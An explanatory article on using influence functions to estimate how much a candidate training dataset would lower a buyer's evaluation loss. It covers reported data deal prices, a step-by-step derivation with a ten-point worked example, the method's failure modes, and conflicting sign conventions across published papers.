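# Using influence functions to estimate how much new training data will lower a buyer's loss

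## What a data buyer needs to know before paying

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a fitted model would change if the data it was fitted to changed slightly. In machine learning, a developer can use them to estimate how much a new dataset would improve a model without training the model on it. This is useful to a developer who has a working model, test cases that represent the model's intended work, and offers from several data sellers, but cannot afford them all.

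A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. A *training example* is one item the model learns from, such as a photograph with its correct label or a passage of text. The *loss* on an example measures how wrong the model's output is, so lower is better. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. The *evaluation loss* is the average loss on held-out examples, which are not used in training and which the buyer chooses to represent what it cares about.

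The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Training repeatedly moves the parameters against the gradient. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes curvature, which is how fast the slopes change as the parameters move. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion times a billion entries, too many to write out. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and is a common way to use purchased data.

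### The quantity to estimate

The buyer wants to know the *loss reduction*, which is the evaluation loss without the new data minus the evaluation loss with it:

$$\text{loss reduction}(D) = L_{\text{eval}}(\theta_{\text{without}}) - L_{\text{eval}}(\theta_{\text{with}})$$

Here $D$ is the dataset on offer, $L_{\text{eval}}$ is the evaluation loss, and the two $\theta$s are the parameters from training without $D$ and with it. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2022) defines a dataset's usefulness this way. In that paper, the model trained without $D$ is the best fit to the data the buyer already holds, and the model trained with $D$ is the best fit to the old and new data together. If the evaluation loss would be 1.20 without a dataset and 1.14 with it, the loss reduction is 0.06.

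The estimated reduction in loss can be negative, which means the data would raise the buyer's loss. Xu and colleagues built ten candidate datasets of handwritten digits and swapped the labels of 1s and 7s with a higher probability in each successive dataset. Datasets with more swapped labels were worth less.

If the developer would have kept training anyway, the right "without" model is one that gets the extra training on old data. Comparing against today's model would credit the seller's data with gains that come from the extra computation.

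### Why the answer differs from buyer to buyer

According to Xu and colleagues, the value of data depends on the data the buyer already has, the complexity of the buyer's model, and the cases the model has to perform on. A developer with a million insurance contracts gains little from ten thousand more of the same kind, while a developer with none may gain a great deal. The order of purchases also matters, because a dataset offered late may score lower once earlier purchases have reduced the loss.

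One of their experiments shows the role of the evaluation set. The buyer's training set held ten photographs of planes for every photograph of a car, but the evaluation set held equal numbers of each, so this buyer was short of photographs of cars. Each candidate dataset held 440 photographs, and the share of planes ranged from 5% to 100%. A buyer short of planes would rank many of the same candidates in the opposite order, even though every photograph is genuine and correctly labelled.

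Two models with the same accuracy can gain different amounts from the same dataset. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) gives the example of two safety classifiers, programs that check an AI system's responses before release. Classifier A wrongly flags 20 of 100 safe responses and lets 40 of 100 harmful ones through. Classifier B flags 16 and lets 44 through. Both are right 70% of the time. A dataset that eliminated every false alarm and changed nothing else would raise A's accuracy to 80% but B's to only 78%.

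The same example shows that the gain also depends on how the buyer uses the data. Suppose a dataset corrects 55% of false alarms and all of the missed harmful responses. Using it as the seller recommends raises A's accuracy from 70% to 95.5%. If A's owner first turns off flagging, all of the classifier's errors become misses, which the dataset corrects, and accuracy reaches 100%. The example is simplified and counts correct decisions instead of loss, but it shows why a seller's report of what the data did for another customer's model is weak evidence of what it will do for the buyer's.

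### Why the buyer cannot simply measure it

The direct way to measure how much a dataset lowers the loss is to train the model with and without it and compare. For ten datasets, that takes ten fine-tuning runs and a baseline. But datasets overlap, so the gain from two together is seldom the sum of their separate gains. Testing every combination of the ten would take 1,023 runs and the baseline. Measuring the value of each example in a dataset of 100,000 would take another 100,000 runs, each with one example left out.

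In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) describe this repeated retraining as the intuitive way to measure an example's effect, but one that takes a lot of computation. They note that for neural networks with several layers, finding a single example's exact effect can be NP-complete in the worst case, which means nobody knows an efficient general method. The random seed, which sets a run's starting point and the order of its data, can also significantly change an example's influence, they write. A small difference between two single runs may therefore be chance, so a careful buyer has to repeat them.

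The size of the gradient on new data is an unreliable guide to how much the data will help, because both unfamiliar examples and wrong labels produce large gradients. The measure takes little compute, and the theory behind it is that a model learns most from unfamiliar data. When Xu and colleagues used it to rank the mislabelled digit datasets, it put them in exactly the wrong order.

A buyer must have a dataset to train on it, but a seller who hands it over has little left to sell. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call this the verification paradox, because buyers cannot judge data without examining it, and examining it lets them copy it. Sellers of good data then have no credible way to distinguish themselves from sellers of bad data. Xu and colleagues propose secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets buyer and seller run a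 calculation on their combined data without either seeing the other's. They learn only the resulting score or, if the score would reveal too much, only a yes or no.

Some developers do run the direct comparison, though on data they have already bought. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data trade, model developers have begun to calculate the return on their purchases and to run ablations, which are training runs that leave out part of the data. They have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess.

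### What buyers have paid

Most data sales are private. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled a list of 24 deals made between 2020 and 2025 from company filings, announcements and press reports. Most are licences or sales by the unit, but the list also includes a legal settlement and a corporate takeover, which are not ordinary purchases of training data. The table gives a selection.

| Data | Buyer | Date | Reported price |
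|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp articles and archive | OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit posts | Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith magazines | OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year |
| Taylor & Francis journals and textbooks | Microsoft | 2023 | About $10 million |
| HarperCollins non-fiction | Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a title |
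| Unpublished video | OpenAI, Meta | January 2025 | $1 to $4 a minute |
| Independent music | European music-AI firms | 2024 | €0.30 to €2 a track |
| Freepik stock images | Unnamed AI firms | 2024 | 2 to 4 cents an image |

Buyers also pay people to create new data. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with such experts, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026).

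In 2026 a market also emerged for companies' internal records, which developers want for teaching AI agents to do office work. In the largest known sale, Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' emails, chats and documents on August 17 with a bid of $10 million (Bomey, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, 2026). Mercor had bid $7.5 million (Huxiu, *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱*, 2026). The first reports counted about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, which made the price 1.7 cents a message. A court filing in November raised the count to about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million chat items (SmarterArticles, *Your Commits Are for Sale*, 2026), or about 0.4 cents a message. The sale was still waiting for the bankruptcy judge's approval on November 11 (Novaknown, *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training*, 2026).

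Smaller companies sell similar records for much less in total but far more per item. One founder who was closing a crypto startup received roughly $25,000 for its code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its workspace files. iFeng's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) reports that Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a startup that had just agreed to a takeover, and that Warmly's founder refused. In China, according to Huxiu, a single record of a user's actions in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a complete piece of office work for about 10,000 yuan.

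Headlines about "AI deals" are a poor guide to the price of training data. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports the findings of Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 such deals and sees training becoming less common in them. Publishers now also seek payment for the use of their articles in chatbot answers. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) describes a multi-year agreement that may or may not involve training.

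Titles, minutes and messages are easy to count, but the counts don't measure how much the data will reduce loss. Nick Heiner, who leads work on training environments at the data company Surge AI, said that one company's chat history can be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined if its conversations are varied and deep enough. His remark comes from an investigation summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). The investigation also found that no company had released tests comparing training on such real-world records with the alternatives.

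### From robust statistics to forward influence

Influence functions began as a tool for finding observations that distort a statistical result. Ordinary linear regression is very sensitive to them. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example where the data lie along the line *y* = 2*x*, except for one stray point at *x* = 5 and *y* = 1.2, where the line would give 10. This point tilts the fitted line so far that it predicts every observation badly.

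In 1974 the statistician Frank Hampel described the influence curve, which measures how fast an estimate changes when a tiny amount of contamination is added at a chosen value. Three years later R. Dennis Cook showed how to measure the effect of deleting one observation from a linear regression, a quantity now called Cook's distance. The method was attractive because it calculates the effect of each deletion from a single fit, without refitting the model for every observation.

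Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017 with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, which traced a model's predictions back to the training examples that influenced them. Later researchers applied influence functions to removing data from trained models and to studying attacks that plant harmful examples. Most of this work estimates what would happen without examples the model has already learned from.

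A data buyer wants to know how training on examples the model has never seen would change its loss. Xu and colleagues call this effect *forward influence*. The mathematics is nearly the same as for removing a training example, because adding and removing both change an example's weight, in opposite directions. The calculation requires gradients on the new data and the evaluation set, and the Hessian of the existing training loss, but it doesn't require training on the new data.

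On the plane and car photographs, the method's ranking of 100 candidate datasets had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the ranking by true loss reduction, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Both rankings run from most to least helpful here (the paper's own formula has the opposite sign). Among the candidates with at least 55% cars, the correlation fell to 0.25, so the score was much better at telling good datasets from bad ones across the whole range than at choosing among those rich in cars. On breast cancer records, the correlation averaged 0.88 over ten repetitions. All of these tests used logistic regression, a simple kind of model whose training loss has a single lowest point that an optimiser can reach almost exactly, which is not guaranteed for neural networks.

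## Deriving the estimated loss reduction

A buyer considering one more training example has the model trained without it and needs to predict the model trained with it. Influence functions first estimate how far the parameters would move, and then how much that movement would change the evaluation loss.

### Giving the new example a small weight

Suppose the buyer holds $n$ training examples, $z_1$ to $z_n$, and write $\ell(z, \theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. Training minimises the average loss:

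$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

The parameters at the minimum, $\hat\theta$, are those of the model trained without the new data. If training also penalises large parameters, $\ell$ includes the penalty.

Now add a candidate example $z$ with a weight of $\epsilon$. The new best parameters are

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left\{ R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z, \theta) \right\}$$

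where "arg min" means the value of $\theta$ that makes the expression smallest. At $\epsilon = 0$ the candidate has no effect and the answer is $\hat\theta$.

Each old example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so a candidate that counts as much as each of them also needs a weight of $1/n$. The objective is then the sum of $n + 1$ losses divided by $n$. Dividing by $n + 1$ to get a true average would give the same parameters, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum. A weight of $-1/n$ on an example already in the training set removes it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that a linear approximation treats adding and removing an example symmetrically.

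### Solving for the parameter shift

At the lowest point of a smooth objective, every slope is zero. With $\nabla$ standing for the gradient with respect to the parameters, the new optimum therefore satisfies

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

For most models, no formula solves this equation directly, because the unknown $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ appears in both gradients. But if $\epsilon$ is small, the new optimum should be close to the old one, and over a short distance a gradient changes almost linearly, at a rate given by the Hessian. This step requires the loss to be twice differentiable, meaning that its gradient and Hessian both exist.

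Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ be the shift in the parameters. Let $H$ be the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, and let $g_z$ and $H_z$ be the gradient and Hessian of the candidate's own loss there. Replacing each gradient with its straight-line approximation gives

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \epsilon\, g_z + \epsilon\, H_z \Delta \approx 0$$

The first term is zero if the buyer's model sits at the optimum of its training objective, which is the next assumption. Collecting the terms that contain $\Delta$ leaves

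$$(H + \epsilon H_z)\,\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, g_z$$

The matrix $\epsilon H_z$ is the curvature that the new example adds to the objective. Since $\Delta$ is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, the product $\epsilon H_z \Delta$ is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^2$. With a thousand training examples, $\epsilon$ is a thousandth and $\epsilon^2$ is a millionth. The standard derivation assumes that the added weight is small enough to drop this term. Xu and colleagues note that dropping it amounts to using the old model's gradient on the new example instead of the new model's.

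If $H$ has an inverse, the shift is then

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_z$$

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression using the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus that gives the exact rate at which $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ changes at $\epsilon = 0$. The approximation is to assume that this rate stays constant as $\epsilon$ increases from 0 to $1/n$.

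### From the shift to the evaluation loss

Let $g_{\text{eval}}$ be the gradient of the evaluation loss at $\hat\theta$. By the chain rule, a small shift $\Delta$ changes the evaluation loss by about $g_{\text{eval}}^\top \Delta$, the sum over all parameters of slope times movement. The loss reduction is the negative of that change. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ gives the inverse-Hessian score:

$$\text{loss reduction}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{eval}}^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

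A positive score means that the example helps. Some papers print the formula with a minus sign because they measure the change in loss.

Many papers, including Sindlinger and colleagues', also omit the factor $1/n$ because it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their ranking. A buyer who wants to know how much an example would lower the loss has to multiply by it. Xu and colleagues introduce the factor at a different point. They use the sum of the old losses instead of their average, so fully adding an example corresponds to $\epsilon = 1$.

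The candidate's gradient $g_z$ is close to zero if the model already handles the example well, so its score is too, whatever the buyer wants the model to do. The evaluation gradient $g_{\text{eval}}$ shows which parameter changes would lower the loss on the buyer's test cases. The inverse Hessian converts the candidate's gradient into a change in the parameters. A parameter barely moves if the old examples constrain it tightly, because the training loss then curves sharply. If the curvature were a hundred times smaller, the same gradient would move the parameter a hundred times as far.

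An experiment by Koh and Liang shows how much the Hessian matters. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored every training image by its effect on a test image of a 7. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every 7 appeared helpful and every 1 appeared harmful. Including it showed that many of the 7s were harmful, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

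### A worked example with ten points

Ten training points have a mean of 0, and the model is a single number $\theta$. The loss on a point $x$ is half the squared distance, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$. The average training loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals the mean, so the trained model is $\hat\theta = 0$. The buyer wants $\theta$ to be close to 1, so the evaluation loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \theta)^2$, which is 0.5 at $\hat\theta$.

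The score has three ingredients:

- The evaluation gradient is $\theta - 1$, which equals $-1$ at $\theta = 0$. Increasing $\theta$ would lower the evaluation loss.
- The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every point, so $H = 1$ and $H^{-1} = 1$.
- The candidate's gradient is $\theta - x$, which equals $-x$ at $\theta = 0$.

The estimated loss reduction is therefore

$$\frac{1}{10} \times (-1) \times 1 \times (-x) = \frac{x}{10}$$

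A candidate at $x = 2$ has an estimated loss reduction of 0.2, and one at $x = -1$ has an estimate of $-0.1$, so adding it is expected to raise the buyer's loss.

This model is simple enough to retrain by hand. The ten points sum to 0, so adding $x$ moves the mean to $x/11$. For $x = 2$, the new parameter is 0.182 and the evaluation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.335, an exact reduction of 0.165. For $x = -1$, the parameter moves to $-0.091$ and the loss rises to 0.595, an exact reduction of $-0.095$. The table also includes two distant candidates.

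| Candidate | Estimated loss reduction | New parameter | New evaluation loss | Exact loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = -1$ | −0.100 | −0.091 | 0.595 | −0.095 |
| $x = 2$ | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.335 | 0.165 |
| $x = 11$ | 1.100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| $x = 22$ | 2.200 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

For the two nearby candidates, the estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size. Of the two distant candidates, the one at 11 is the best possible purchase because it moves the parameter exactly to 1. The one at 22 has twice the estimate but is worthless, because it moves the parameter as far above 1 as it was below. Both estimates exceed the evaluation loss of 0.5. When a loss cannot fall below zero, an estimated reduction larger than its current value shows that the straight-line approximation is inaccurate.

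### Where the gap comes from

For $x = 2$ the estimate is too high by 0.035, and about half of that error comes from dropping the curvature term. The gradient of the new point's loss shrinks in magnitude as the parameter moves towards that point, from 2 at the old optimum to 1.82 at the new one. The formula keeps it at 2, so it predicts a shift of 0.2 instead of the true 0.182. At an evaluation slope of $-1$, this overstates the loss reduction by 0.018.

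The other 0.017 comes from the curvature of the evaluation loss. Its slope is $-1$ at the old parameter but only $-0.82$ at the new one, so the last part of the movement lowers the loss by less than the first part. An extra term accounts for this:

$$\text{loss reduction} \approx -\,g_{\text{eval}}^\top \Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_{\text{eval}}\,\Delta$$

Here $H_{\text{eval}}$, the Hessian of the evaluation loss, equals 1 in this example. With the true shift, the formula gives $0.182 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.182)^2 = 0.165$, which is the exact loss reduction.

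For $x = -1$ the two errors partly cancel. Ignoring the candidate's curvature overstates the harm by 0.009, while ignoring the evaluation loss's curvature understates it by 0.004. The estimate is therefore more accurate for the harmful point than for the helpful one. The evaluation loss curves upwards here, so its curvature always makes a shift less helpful or more harmful.

The curvature of the evaluation loss matters most when the evaluation gradient is close to zero. If the buyer's target were 0 instead of 1, the model would already match it perfectly and every candidate would score zero, even though adding $x = 2$ would raise the evaluation loss by 0.017. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) handles this case by basing its score on the second-order term.

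Both errors shrink quickly as the training set grows. With 100 training points instead of ten, the estimate for $x = 2$ is 0.02, which is about 2% too high. With 1,000 points, it is about 0.2% too high. The error falls in proportion to $1/n^2$, faster than the effect of one example, which falls in proportion to $1/n$.

*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same argument for ignoring second-order terms, provided that $n^2$ is much larger than the number of parameters. It gives an added example a weight of $1/(n+1)$ instead of $1/n$. In the ten-point example, this weight would predict the shift of 0.182 exactly, because every point has the same curvature. The only remaining error would come from the evaluation loss.

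### Keeping the new example's curvature

A more accurate method keeps $\epsilon H_z$ and solves for the shift with the full matrix $H + \epsilon H_z$. This is a *Newton step*, one round of a standard procedure for finding a minimum. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that it finds the new parameters exactly when the loss is quadratic, as in the ten-point example. They also analysed a simple form of logistic regression with $d$ parameters and far more than $d^2$ training examples. When one training example is removed, the Newton step's average error in the parameters is proportional to $d/n^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. The gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step is proportional to $d^{3/2}/n^2$, so the Newton step's advantage grows with the number of parameters.

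For linear and logistic regression, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) gives a shortcut, which is to multiply the estimated effect of removing an example by $1/(1 - h)$. Here $h$ is the example's *leverage*, the share of the curvature in its own direction that comes from that example. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives the exact formula for ordinary linear regression, which has the same denominator. For an added example, the same algebra gives a factor of $1/(1 + h)$, with $h$ measured against the old data. In the ten-point example, $h$ is 0.1, and dividing the predicted shift of 0.2 by 1.1 gives the true shift of 0.182.

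Papers on removing data often report that influence functions underestimate the effect. Because of the opposite signs, this warning can mislead a buyer, who is adding data. If one of the ten original points were at 2, removing it would raise the evaluation loss by 0.247, while the formula predicts 0.2. Adding a point at 2 lowers the loss by only 0.165, and the formula again predicts 0.2.

The correction matters more when the buyer has fewer examples for each parameter. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on film reviews, using logistic regression with 512 input features. When examples far outnumbered features, the ordinary and corrected estimates were similar. As they shrank the training set, the ordinary estimate got worse while the corrected one stayed accurate.

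### When the assumptions fail

Some losses have no useful second derivative. The hinge loss, used by a type of classifier called a support vector machine, is two straight lines that meet at a corner. Its curvature is zero on both sides, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to the corner. Koh and Liang greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples when they applied influence functions to this loss. When they calculated the scores with a smooth curve that closely follows the hinge, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the true changes.

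The assumption that the model is at an optimum often fails for neural networks, because developers usually stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is then not zero, so retraining with a new example would move the parameters partly because training continued. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) treats that extra movement as a nuisance. Comparing against a model that gets extra training on the old data removes most of it.

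The remaining difficulty is inverting $H$. If the training loss is *strictly convex*, with positive curvature in every direction, then $H$ has an inverse and there is only one optimum. Xu and colleagues note that it is enough for the Hessian of the old and new data together to have positive curvature in every direction, which is a weaker condition. Large neural networks often fail even this condition. They have more parameters than the data can determine, so the loss is flat in some directions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that $H$ can then have no inverse or can have negative curvature. In a direction with negative curvature, the formula moves the parameters the wrong way, which raises the loss on the example the developer has just added.

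Nearly flat directions also make the inverse Hessian numerically unstable, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. If the curvature in some direction is 0.0001, its inverse is 10,000, so multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns a gradient error of 0.001 in that direction into an error of 10.

The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. This replaces $H^{-1}$ with $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the inverse of that tiny curvature falls from 10,000 to about 99. Damping only works if $\lambda$ is larger than the magnitude of any negative curvature, so Grosse and colleagues also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature.

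Damping changes what the score estimates. As Bae and colleagues explain, it is equivalent to penalising the model for moving away from its current parameters. In the ten-point example, damping with $\lambda = 1$ would halve every estimate but leave the ranking unchanged, because there is only one parameter. With many parameters, damping reduces movement in flat directions more than in steep ones, which can reorder the candidates.

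Bae and colleagues found that for neural networks, influence estimates often poorly matched the results of retraining without an example. Most of the mismatch came from damping, unfinished training, and the difference between retraining from a random start and continuing from the current model. Influence functions describe small changes around the current parameters, so they are more suitable for a buyer who plans to continue training the current model than for one who plans to start again.

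Koh and Liang tested the continuing case on a small image network with 2,616 parameters. Training had not converged after 500,000 steps and the Hessian had negative curvature, so they used damping of 0.01. They removed the 100 most influential training images one at a time, each time training for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging for small changes to a small network, but a purchased dataset usually changes the model much more than one image does.

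### Why scoring is cheap

The order of multiplication makes the method affordable. The formula contains three factors, and only $g_z$ depends on the candidate. The buyer can multiply the other two once and keep the result:

$$v = H^{-1} g_{\text{eval}}, \qquad \text{loss reduction}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, v^\top g_z$$

The vector $v$ has one number for each parameter. Once $v$ is computed, scoring each candidate takes one gradient calculation and one dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. In the ten-point example, $v$ is $-1$, and scoring another candidate only requires multiplying its gradient by $-0.1$. Scoring 100,000 candidates then takes a similar amount of computation to one training pass through the data.

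Working in the other order would require calculating $H^{-1} g_z$ separately for every candidate. According to Grosse and colleagues, avoiding this is one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining. It is also a reason to accept the error from dropping the curvature term, because a Newton step uses a different matrix for every candidate and the buyer would generally have to solve a new system of equations each time.

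Doing the first step by writing out and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, which is infeasible for a large network. Koh and Liang instead solve $Hv = g_{\text{eval}}$ with repeated *Hessian-vector products*, each of which multiplies the Hessian by a vector without storing the Hessian. For one training example, such a product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. Even so, the calculation can take thousands of steps, and the largest models need further approximations.

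Reusing $v$ also suits private appraisals. Xu and colleagues have the buyer calculate $v$ on its own computers from its own data, without encryption. Only the candidate's gradient and the dot product then require the slow encrypted calculation with the seller. They compared this method with short encrypted fine-tuning runs that took the same amount of time, using the digit datasets with swapped labels. The influence scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the datasets' usefulness. For fine-tuning, the correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 depending on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Influence functions don't need a learning rate.

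The stored vector is valid only for one model and one evaluation set. If the buyer changes the test cases, $g_{\text{eval}}$ changes, although a saved inverse Hessian remains usable. If the buyer adds an example and retrains, both $g_{\text{eval}}$ and the inverse Hessian can change. In the ten-point example, after the buyer purchases $x = 2$ and retrains, the old vector would still give a second point at 2 a score of 0.2, but recalculating at the new parameter gives 0.135.

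## Getting the sign right

The inverse-Hessian score derived above is positive when an example should lower the buyer's loss, but many papers and programs use the opposite sign. A buyer who confuses the two conventions reverses the ranking, and a more accurate estimate then puts the most harmful data at the top more reliably.

### Two choices that set the sign

An influence score can estimate the effect of either adding an example to the training data or removing it. That effect can be expressed as the change in loss (the loss afterwards minus the loss before) or as the reduction in loss, which is the negative of the change. Switching only one of these choices flips the score's sign, and switching both leaves it unchanged.

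The table shows the four combinations for the point at $x = 2$ in the ten-point example. This point has an estimated loss reduction of 0.2. For removal, we assume the point is already in the training set.

| | Loss change | Loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the example | −0.2 (positive means harmful) | +0.2 (positive means helpful) |
| Removing the example | +0.2 (positive means helpful) | −0.2 (positive means harmful) |

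A buyer can often tell the sign convention from the printed formula. If the formula is $g_{\text{eval}}^\top H^{-1} g_z$ with no minus sign in front, a positive score means that the example helps, whether the author was thinking of adding the example or removing it. A minus sign in front reverses this, so a positive score means that the example harms. Both readings assume that both gradients are of a loss. If the evaluation instead uses a measure where higher is better, such as accuracy, the meaning of the sign is reversed.

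### What a positive score means in published papers

Koh and Liang define influence as the rate at which the loss on a test example rises when a training example gets more weight. A positive score therefore means the training example is harmful. To predict how removing the example would change the loss, they multiply the score by $-1/n$. Their charts comparing predictions with actual retraining show this predicted change, so a positive value in the charts means the example is helpful. A reader who takes the formula from the text and the interpretation from the charts gets the sign wrong.

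*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), a method for finding training examples that explain a prediction, puts a minus sign in front of the same rate, so positive scores mark helpful examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, which covers any measure of quality, including loss, also uses positive for helpful. It calls helpful examples *proponents* and harmful ones *opponents*. These terms are safer than "positive" and "negative" when a buyer compares papers.

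*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* describes the choice of sign as arbitrary. According to its appendix, it subtracts the old loss from the new loss, as Koh and Liang do. But a positive score marks a helpful example in this paper and a harmful one in Koh and Liang's, because this paper estimates the effect of removing an example, while Koh and Liang estimate the effect of giving it more weight.

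Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of estimating influence in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They define a positive score to mean that the change to the training data increases whatever the researcher is measuring. If the researcher is measuring loss, a positive score means the example is harmful when the change is to give it more weight, and helpful when the change is to remove it. They flip the signs of existing methods where necessary to fit this convention, so a method's scores in their paper can have the opposite sign from those in the paper that introduced it.

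One paper can also use two sign conventions. Grens, Simões and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions*, studied a model that predicts the spectra of planets outside the solar system. When they discuss influence on loss, a positive value means the training example is harmful. Their own score measures influence on the predicted value instead, because the true spectra will be unknown during the space mission. They leave out the usual minus sign and call the omission "purely interpretational", so a positive score means that removing the training example would raise the prediction, which may make it more or less accurate.

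The table applies each convention for loss to the point at $x = 2$, leaving out the factor $1/n$.

| Source | A positive score means | Score of the helpful point at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | More weight on the example raises the loss | −2 |
| Barshan and colleagues | More weight on the example lowers the loss | +2 |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | The example improves the measure of quality | +2 |
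| *Flat Validation Minima* | Removing the example raises the loss | +2 |
| Li and colleagues, with more weight | More weight on the example raises the loss | −2 |
| Grens and colleagues, for loss | Including the example raises the loss | −2 |

Under Koh and Liang's convention, a candidate at $x$ in the ten-point example scores $-x$, so the point at 2 scores −2 and the point at −1 scores +1. A buyer who sorts from highest to lowest and buys the top candidate gets the point at −1, which raises the evaluation loss. The best purchase, the point at 11, scores −11 and is far down the list.

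### A sign error in a paper on buying data

Although Xu and colleagues wrote for data buyers, the formula they print for scoring a dataset has the wrong sign for their own definition of usefulness as loss reduction. Equation 7, which is the score, is equivalent to

$$f(D) = -\,g_{\text{eval}}^\top H^{-1}\, \bar g_D$$

where $\bar g_D$ is the average gradient over the dataset on offer. Apart from its scale, this is an estimate of the loss change. A dataset containing only the point at 2 would score −2, even though adding it lowers the loss.

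The derivation in the paper's appendix gives the opposite sign. Equation 10 approximates usefulness with a difference between parameters:

$$\text{usefulness}(D) \approx g_{\text{eval}}^\top (\theta_{\text{without}} - \theta_{\text{with}})$$

Equation 19 gives the shift caused by adding the data, $\theta_{\text{with}} - \theta_{\text{without}}$, as $-H^{-1}$ times the sum of the dataset's gradients, before scaling. Equation 10 subtracts in the other order, which cancels the minus sign, so the result is a positive multiple of $g_{\text{eval}}^\top H^{-1} \bar g_D$, as in the derivation above.

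The minus sign in equation 7 is probably left over from a shorter, earlier version of the paper, which defined usefulness as the loss with the new data minus the loss without it. The minus sign was correct for that definition, which measures the change in loss. The definition later changed, but the formula stayed the same. The earlier version had a different error: combining its equations 5 and 6 gives a plus sign where equation 7 has a minus. The minus sign is still there in *Better Incentives* (Xu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes this work. The dissertation chapter also scores datasets by fine-tuning on them, using a formula that gives the loss reduction, so its two scores have opposite signs for the same helpful dataset.

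The reported results don't show which sign the experiments used. For the plane and car photographs, Xu and colleagues report that the ranking by score has a correlation of 0.923 with the ranking by usefulness and −0.927 with the ranking by test accuracy. A dataset that lowers the loss usually raises accuracy, so the two correlations should have the same sign if all three rankings run from worst to best.

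These two numbers also limit how the rankings by usefulness and accuracy can relate to each other. Their correlation can be no higher than

$$(0.923)(-0.927) + \sqrt{(1 - 0.923^2)(1 - 0.927^2)} = -0.71$$

As plotted, usefulness and accuracy rank the datasets in nearly opposite orders. The datasets that lowered the loss most are very unlikely to have also lowered accuracy most, so one ranking probably runs from best to worst and the other from worst to best.

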